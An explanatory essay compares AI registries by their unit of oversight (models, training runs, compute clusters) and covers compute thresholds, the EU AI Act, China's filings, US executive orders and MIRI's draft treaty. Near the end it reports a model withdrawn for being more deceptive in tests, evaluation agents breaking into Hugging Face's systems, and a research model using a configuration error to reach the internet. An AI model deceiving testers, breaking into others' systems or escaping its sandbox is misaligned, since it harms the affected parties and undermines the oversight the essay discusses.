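# Registering AI models, training runs or compute clusters as the unit of oversight

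## What an AI registry could list

An AI registry is an official list of things that companies must register, with required information about each. Governments already keep such lists for ships, aircraft and clinical trials. A registry of advanced AI could list models (the trained systems), the training runs that produce them, the compute clusters where the runs take place, or the developers. The kind of thing that gets its own entry is the registry's *unit*, and the choice of unit determines who has to file, when, and what an inspector can later examine.

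The most basic use of a registry entry is identification. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, investigators can use the registry to connect the model behind it to a company and a responsible person. An entry also contains information that officials would otherwise have to request case by case, such as where a training run took place and how much computation it used. A registry also makes later rules easier to apply. If a parliament decides next year to require security tests, it can address the requirement to everyone already registered, without first having to find out who they are.

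A registrar has to accept any complete and truthful entry, and registration alone gives no permission. Under a licensing system, an authority examines each application and can refuse it, attach conditions, or withdraw its consent later. Car owners, for example, register a car by supplying facts about it but must pass a test to get a driving licence.

Some AI proposals blur the line between registration and licensing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views do not bind the UN, describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. The developer would only have to file a form, but could not train the model without it. The board observed that this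 could enable a licensing system that reserves large-scale computing for certified developers from participating countries. A scheme can fairly be considered a licence if an official may refuse a complete and truthful entry, even if the statute calls it a registry.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development when audits find the risks unacceptable. A registry could not pause development, which may make it easier to agree on. States that would reject a foreign veto over their companies might still accept a list. But the UN board warned that even basic facts, such as the location of chips or the amount of computing capacity, could reveal strategically sensitive information.

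### From chips to release

Models, training runs and compute clusters enter a registry at different points in the life of an AI system. For example, a developer might plan to train a new language model on 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, which are widely used AI chips.

Before any training starts, a data centre operator installs chips and networks them into a compute cluster so that they can work on one job. The operator may be the developer itself or a cloud company that rents the machines out. A registry of clusters could list the cluster at this stage, and the owner or operator of the building would most naturally file the entry.

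The developer then starts pre-training, the first and most general stage. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, over weeks or months until the model can predict text well. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Both stages are training runs, since a training run is any continuous or planned series of computations that sets or changes a model's weights. A registry of runs could list a run before its computations begin, based on the developer's plan, and the cluster's operator could confirm the entry.

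Training produces a finished set of weights, the first finished object that a registry of models can list. The developer usually uses the model internally before anyone outside the company can. Its staff run the model to write code, do research or help build the next model. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Later the developer may sell access to the model, publish the weights for anyone to download, or do neither. A model registry therefore has to specify when a model must be entered, and one that waits for release leaves out the whole period of internal use. Governments have begun to treat that period as risky in its own right. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, nine heads of state and government and nine companies agreed that developers should be able to shut models down "during training and internal use" as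 well as afterwards.

A developer is involved from the purchase or rental of chips through to release, so a registry of developers could list it at any stage, or before any of them. But an entry that only identified the company would contain nothing about any particular system.

Models, training runs and clusters do not match one to one. A single cluster can host dozens of runs in a year, and in distributed training a single run spreads over several sites. One pre-trained model can have many post-trained variants. A developer in one country can also rent a cluster in another, and each country's registrar would then hold only part of the information. Even if a list of clusters and a list of models both covered the same industry perfectly, they would differ in length, names and entry dates.

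### Unit and trigger

Besides a unit, a registry rule needs a trigger, the condition that makes registration compulsory. The unit and the trigger can come from different stages of the chain. The European Union's AI Act applies its duties to models but identifies the most powerful ones by their *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train them. Its threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered models, starting at 10^26 FLOP. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 used the same 10^26 threshold but applied it to training runs.

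Training compute is the usual trigger for registration because it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers call this pattern "scaling laws", although critics point out that it is an observed regularity that may not continue. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for selecting models to test further for danger.

The alternatives also have problems. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on thresholds the review draws on, consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and find no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The number of weights is easy to state but harder to monitor than compute. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict. Models can't be tested before they exist, so a registry of planned runs or of clusters could use only forecasts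 of capabilities, while a registry of finished models could use test results.

Lawmakers have good reason to put the unit and the trigger in separate provisions, because the trigger will need revising far more often. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, while growth in spending is a reason to raise it. The UN board estimated that the compute used for frontier training doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that pace, training runs would pass a threshold ten times larger than today's biggest run within about twenty months, and a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover many. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 treaty proposal would have states meet at least once a year to review the number. Heim and Koessler thought a review might be necessary every couple of months.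 A registrar can manage such frequent changes if the forms, the registrants and the inspectors stay the same when the number moves.

People often confuse what a registry lists with what triggers registration. The objection that a small model can be dangerous, for instance, is an objection to using a compute threshold as the trigger. Someone who accepts it can still favour a registry of models or developers with a different condition for entry.

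### Counting training compute

Since so many rules and proposals use training compute, it helps to know how to estimate it from a cluster:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations that a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. For an H100 it is about 990 trillion FLOP per second (9.9 × 10^14) at 16-bit precision, the number format assumed here. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves; chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If the developer's 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the sum is:

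10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This run is about three times the 10^25 threshold and less than a third of 10^26. The developer would have to register under the European threshold but not the American one. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, the run would need about 32,500 chips.

Most proposals for international agreements set lower compute thresholds than existing laws do. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from PauseAI. The formula converts these thresholds into time on the example cluster.

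| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time for 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | about 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Bilge | about 7 hours |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | about 3 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; PauseAI | about 29 days |
| 10^26 | SB 1047; proposed US rule of 2024 | about 292 days |

A registry based on the top row of the table would include almost any serious experiment on such a cluster, while one based on the bottom row would miss a three-month run on 10,000 chips.

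Utilisation is the hardest term in the formula to verify. An inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed and check records of when a job began and ended, but utilisation depends on how well the developer's software runs. Often the uncertainty doesn't matter, and the example run stays between the two legal thresholds at any utilisation from 30% to 50%. But a 90-day run on 35,000 H100s comes to about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 0.94 × 10^26 at 35%, so five percentage points decide whether the developer has a duty to register. Compute accounting applies the same formula to everything a cluster did over a period, to check whether the declared uses add up to what the cluster could have done.

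The formula also does not specify which computations to count. Researchers disagree on whether to count only pre-training or to add post-training and even inference. Thirty further days of post-training on the example cluster, at the same utilisation, would add about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the European threshold by itself. A rule that counted only pre-training would exclude all of it.

### Four questions for choosing a unit

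A registry needs a unit that the law can define clearly enough for the registrar and the registrant to agree on whether there is one entry, two or none. For example, a developer that adds 2,000 chips in the building next door may have enlarged its cluster or built another. If it fine-tunes its model for lawyers, it may have made a new model or a version of the old one.

Hardware is harder to keep off a registry than a model, because people can copy model weights but not chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also stressed that chip production is concentrated in a few companies, with TSMC alone making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But the board acknowledged that smugglers can move chips and that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions. A list of known clusters is also of little help against clusters that nobody has declared.

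The timing of registration also matters, because a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. In the worked example, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on its thirtieth day. A duty to register that begins then gives two months' notice before the run ends, while one based on planned compute gives notice before the run starts. Registration at release would come later than both, perhaps after months of internal use.

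Entries may also need to be checked by inspection or through hardware. The board wrote that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It judged that outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, the amount, use and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with testing procedures. But outsiders cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings with present techniques. The main difficulty in choosing a unit is that chips are the easiest thing to find and count, but it is hard to tell from their number what a model trained on them will be able to do.

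### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but did not specify the thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the 22, though 32 states and the European Commission supported the call by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed that month on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, which was not yet working in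 mid-November, according to VOA (2026). Neither the call nor the announced terms of the dialogue and the channel mention registration. The closest thing to a shared list is the public repository of evaluation findings that signatories agreed to create in the Paris Declaration of 9 November, but the declaration does not require anyone to register models, training runs or clusters.

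## The case for registering models

Supporters of a model registry think oversight should follow the model because it is what has the capabilities. Testers measure what a model can do, customers build products on it, thieves copy its weights, and its developer decides whether to release it. The chips that trained it may be running an unrelated job a week later. Investigators who had traced an attack to a model would learn little from a registry entry for a data centre.

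Post-training strengthens the case for registering models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Model Registries* that fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than the first stage of training but can change a model's behaviour greatly. It turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the conversational ChatGPT. Other researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, and called the result BadLlama. Such changes would barely affect the compute total.

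A register of models can also record which ones have public weights, so that officials know which problems they can still contain. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can cut off access, but nobody can do that once the weights are public.

### Two proposals for a national registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publisher. They complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose.

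Under the proposal, each country would register models above a threshold based on size and capabilities, set slightly higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or data files. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration.

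The ban on using unregistered models makes the registry enforceable. It also makes the scheme closer to licensing than the proposal suggests. The proposal would punish deceptive disclosures with at least de-registration, which would take the model off the market. The registrar still could not refuse to register a model whose disclosures were honest.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most registrants to be harmless but thought the list would still be useful, because a company that avoided such a light requirement would attract attention. This reasoning applies to a company that sells access to its model, since customers can check the list, but a developer that trains a model quietly and never sells it would not attract attention.

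The 2024 report turned this short article into a full design. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the two texts are one line of thinking and not independent support for each other. Under the example thresholds in the report, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one);
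- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses at any one time;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model either trained mainly on data about a high-risk field or had shown that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields were nuclear, chemical and biological technology, hacking, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself. The last condition would cover small specialised models because its threshold was a thousandth of the first condition's.

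McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to select models by testing their capabilities, but judged the tests of 2024 inadequate. Research they cite found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, so the compute thresholds would need constant revision. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP of training in September 2024 would take about 10^25 around the start of 2027, and a model trained with that amount would not meet the first condition.

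### What an entry would contain

The authors tried to limit the form to facts that a developer already has.

| Part of the entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, registration number, emergency contact |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters |
| Compute | Total FLOP including post-training, to within 10% |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text, images or genetic data |
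| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters used; name of any cloud provider |
| Security | Protection of the weights, training data and source code |
| Tests | Methods and results of whatever evaluations the developer ran |
| Use | Main purposes, openness of the weights and code, monitoring after release |

The 10% margin for compute is tighter than it looks because utilisation is hard to verify. An official would need good records from the developer to check the figure.

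McKernon and colleagues left two things out of their proposed registry: the locations of data centres, which could help saboteurs and spies, and the sources of training data, which companies guard closely. They would keep nearly everything else confidential, and the public could search the registry only to check whether a given model was on it. Even so, the database would describe the security measures and dangerous abilities of every leading model. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not always keep their files secure, citing the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

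Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, either directly or through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), and would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The authors thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department had just proposed, would be a constant burden and reveal little more. Yearly updates, they thought, would leave entries out of date because the field moves so fast.

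A separate entry for every variant would overwhelm the registry. OpenAI presented GPT-3 as eight models, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. The proposed solution borrows a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a manufacturer register several strengths of one medicine together. A developer would group similar models into a *family* and give full details only for the most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a complete submission if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would only add the new version's name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

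Suppose a family's largest member took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A version with 15% more compute would need only a name, and one with 25% more would need a full submission. But if the registrar always measured from the previous largest version, five steps of 15% would double the compute without requiring a full submission. The twice-yearly updates should catch some of this growth, and measuring from the last full submission would prevent the problem.

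Developers also have an incentive to put all their models into one family. One proposed remedy is to apply the strictest requirement on any member to the whole family. If one version became capable enough to need stronger security, the weaker versions would have to meet the same standard, so the developer would have a reason to put them in separate families.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration first through customers and second through fines. Businesses would have to check that any model above the thresholds was registered, much as banks must check who their customers are. A phone maker or search company that faced penalties for using an unregistered model would demand guarantees from its supplier. Developers that failed to register could also be fined a share of their annual turnover, because a fixed fine that would ruin a small academic team might not deter a large company.

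The report supports this with comparisons to other industries. European companies must register chemicals that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the FDA keeps lists of drugs and medical devices. These examples show that registration is an ordinary burden for a risky industry, but they are weaker evidence about which unit to register. American drug makers register their establishments and list their products under them, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register as organisations, with inspections and background checks.

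### The EU AI Act

The 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act would have put models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database, which Hadfield and colleagues opposed as a threat to trade secrets. Lawmakers instead required *providers*, the companies that offer the models, to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can dispute the presumption.

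Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The developer in the worked example would know from its plan before training began. Even if it noticed only on passing the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission about six weeks into the 90-day run. A model can therefore have an entry before it is finished.

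The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model covered by the presumption, this is mainly a compute figure. The provider must also keep more detailed technical documentation, including the architecture, number of parameters and training data, and hand it over on request.

A provider that disagrees with the classification can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may then consider test results and the number of users as well as compute, so a model below 10^25 FLOP can still qualify. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation.

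The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can become a provider with duties of its own.

### China's filings

China requires registration based on a service's possible influence on the public, with no compute threshold. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days of launch, the provider files its name, the service's form and field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment and a text for publication. McKernon and colleagues describe the system as a way to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

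The 2023 measures on generative AI added a security assessment for public services with the same influence. The file for a large model includes the developer's safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the file and can reject it, so this filing is a licence in the sense used here. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration with a local office.

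The regulator counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. These totals are far larger than a list of frontier models would be, because a modest chatbot can qualify if the public uses it. A powerful model that a company uses only internally falls outside the 2023 measures.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates no registry, but it does make the model the unit of oversight and a capability the trigger. American agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary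 framework with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose which partners get early access, for instance to protect critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

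A capability trigger avoids a weakness of compute thresholds because it would cover a small model that is excellent at hacking and exclude a huge one that is poor at it. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking. Developers can estimate their own FLOP from chips and hours, but only people with access to the classified test can tell where its threshold is, so the framework begins with a question to the government.

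The framework itself is also secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it remained unclear which models it covers. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

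A secret rule favours the companies that have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework. Learning about a rule late would also harm these developers most, since they cannot take back published weights.

Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto pre-approval system, on the grounds that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. Both episodes are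 good evidence that officials can restrict a release informally, but they do not show how the framework works, because the agencies did not finish it until August.

The legal basis for compulsion looks weak. According to an analysis at Just Security, a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke, and courts would quickly block one without it. A company may still cooperate to avoid a fight with its own government. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* lists national security scrutiny and damage to reputation as the likely consequences of staying out.

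### Registration at release comes late

The main objection to a model registry is that if developers register a model at release, they have already trained it and used it internally. Developers that don't offer a model to the public never register it.

McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone steals its weights. They chose release as the point for registration partly because earlier entries would be less reliable, since a developer cannot yet report the model's capabilities or the compute used in fine-tuning. Many experimental models are also never released, and registering them all would burden both developers and regulators. Release also gives many outsiders access to the model, and they may find uses that the developer did not expect.

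Their reply to the objection is that governments can require registration at release first and move it earlier once they have the staff and developers' cooperation. Their own comparisons support earlier registration, since American companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear plants face review from the design phase. The EU's two-week rule shows that a law can use the model as its unit of oversight and still require notice during training.

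But an earlier registration date weakens the original argument. Before the weights exist, nobody can test, steal or release the model, and the entry can list little more than the planned chips, compute, data and finishing date. Developers would effectively be registering a training run. Registering models at first internal use would avoid this problem because testers could examine the finished weights by then, but officials would still learn of a model only after training had ended.

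## The case for registering training runs

A model gets its abilities from training runs. Before pre-training its weights are random numbers, and every later change to them happens in another run. A registry of runs would therefore cover each step at which a developer might create something dangerous, including steps towards models that nobody outside the company ever uses. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company still hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. A registry of runs could list both the training that produced GPT-6.1 Astra and any further training, even though a registry of released models would have no entry for it. It would still miss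 some gains in ability, such as those developers get from finished weights by using better prompts and tools.

Developers also have to plan large runs in advance because of the amount of hardware involved, so they can tell a government about a run before it starts. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can also stop a run halfway and continue later from a saved copy of the weights.

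Stopping a run is easier than controlling the model that comes out of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. A registrar could not forbid a run, but a parliament could later build on the registry to require official approval for runs.

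The choice of unit matters most for an international limit on training. The treaty proposals with compute thresholds limit how many operations a developer may use in training, so someone has to count the operations in each run. A list of finished models would reveal a breach only after it had happened, and a list of clusters would show only who could commit one. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A nuclear test, like a training run, is an event with a measurable size, and the two governments could limit that size without agreeing on which warheads the other side might own.

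### The US rule proposed in 2024

The United States came close to creating a standing register of training runs in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models or holding very large computing clusters. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. It then proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September.

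The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a training run on rented chips in Norway. A foreign company that rented an American cluster from abroad would not have had to report its run, although the cluster's American owner might have had to report the cluster.

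Either of two activities would have triggered the duty to report:

1. conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 operations;
2. acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The rule's first trigger was any AI training run of the required size, and a company can calculate that size from its plan. This was simpler than the order behind the rule, which was about "dual-use foundation models" and defined them partly by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. BIS planned a separate survey for models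 trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

At the 16-bit speed used here, the cluster trigger equals about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and smaller clusters could do the same work more slowly. At the same utilisation, the developer of the 90-day run on 35,000 H100s discussed earlier would have had to report the run but not the cluster, which has only about a third of the speed needed for the cluster trigger. The owner of a cluster that met the trigger would have had to report it even if it only served chatbot users.

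Companies would have emailed their notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year. Each notice would have had to identify the covered activities planned for the following six months. Because these periods overlap, a developer that planned far enough ahead would have listed the same run in two notices before starting it.

The notice itself could be short. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer all of them. If the answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit, and it had seven days to answer any further request for clarification. The questions had to cover:

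- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

An entry that began with a planned run would have come to describe the resulting model. All four topics concern models, although the executive order also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster. BIS could have collected that information too, because the rule let it ask about other subjects.

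The timetable worked well only for companies that planned early. A developer that decided in March to start a 90-day run on 1 July would notify BIS on 15 April, eleven weeks ahead, and could answer BIS's questions before training began. But if it decided on 20 April to start the run on 1 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July, the 76th day of the run. It would then have 30 days to answer questions, so it could finish training before BIS learned anything more than that the run existed. A duty to notify BIS within a few days of any new decision to train would have closed this gap.

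After reporting an activity, a company had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report before it could stop filing. These confirmations would have helped BIS tell whether a company had stopped training large models or had only stopped filing.

BIS expected the rule to be a light burden. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds, and that all respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. The answers would have stayed confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. BIS justified the rule mainly on national defence grounds. It wanted to know whether American military suppliers could get reliable and secure models, and whether adversaries might use such models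 for weapons. The rule gave BIS no power to approve or refuse a run.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as a proposal still open to change in November 2024. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. A later president could probably order similar reports under the act without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps it in force.

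### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest detailed proposal for overseeing runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Aaron Scher and three colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

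The draft sorts runs by their total compute. Its lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is a ten-thousandth of the one in the American rule.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft | Time for 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval | Up to 42 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report, approval and monitoring | 42 minutes to about 3 days |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than about 3 days |
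| Post-training above 10^23 | Prohibited | More than about 7 hours |

The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s in the worked example would use about 31 times the maximum. The draft also prevents developers from lowering their totals by changing the number format, because they must count the total in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

A government would report a run in the middle band to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, before training started. The report would include all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the office could ask for checkpoints, which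 are saved copies of the model's weights, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

This is a licensing system, but its reporting duty could exist without the rest. MIRI describes a staged path in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before they negotiated any binding limits. That early stage would amount to a registry of runs shared by two governments, with no approvals.

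Like McKernon and colleagues, Scher and colleagues use compute only as a proxy for capabilities, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

The treaty's drafters chose 10^24 FLOP as the upper limit because they expect models trained below it with 2025 methods to be safe. The limit was also slightly below the compute used to train strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, which they estimate took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Setting the limit below existing practice leaves a margin for better algorithms. The drafters cite research that found that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years, a run at the limit could match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, without breaching the treaty. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though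 the drafters concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

The lower threshold is meant to spare hobbyists and most small research projects. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. That is correct at peak speed, but at 40% utilisation the chips would need about 18 days, so accidental breaches are even less likely than the draft suggests. Models trained at this scale had so far appeared harmless. The international office would also use tests on models trained between the two thresholds to judge how fast algorithms were improving and whether to lower the limits.

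The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. Without this limit, a developer could add almost another 10^24 FLOP of training to one of these models. The draft treats any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. Thirty days of post-training on the example cluster would use about a hundred times that much.

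These numbers are hard to defend as a measure of danger. By 2025 dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP were in ordinary use without causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what level is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely would give more weight to the lost medical, scientific and commercial benefits. The draft does allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit.

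Besides a list of training runs, the proposal would require monitoring nearly all AI clusters, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on training at sites they did not know about. Even according to the proposal, governments lack the political will for such an agreement today.

### Pausing and restarting by run

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that a company can apply controls to individual runs. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence about the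 models' behaviour before the largest one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements for it, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed the training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

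In August, an order covering the whole Astra model would have been less precise than one covering individual runs. Some Astra training already met the new security standards and could go ahead, while the delayed large runs were for future versions of the model. OpenAI's rules also depended on more than compute. It applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra or with models built for cybersecurity, and its monitoring rules depended partly on whether a model could use tools. Governments registering runs for the same reasons would need to record the starting model and its access to tools and the internet, as well as the planned FLOP.

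These pauses are weaker evidence that governments could pause training runs. OpenAI itself chose which runs to stop, set the conditions for restarting them, and announced the dates. It also didn't announce a compute figure for the delayed run, so outsiders can't tell whether that run would have passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

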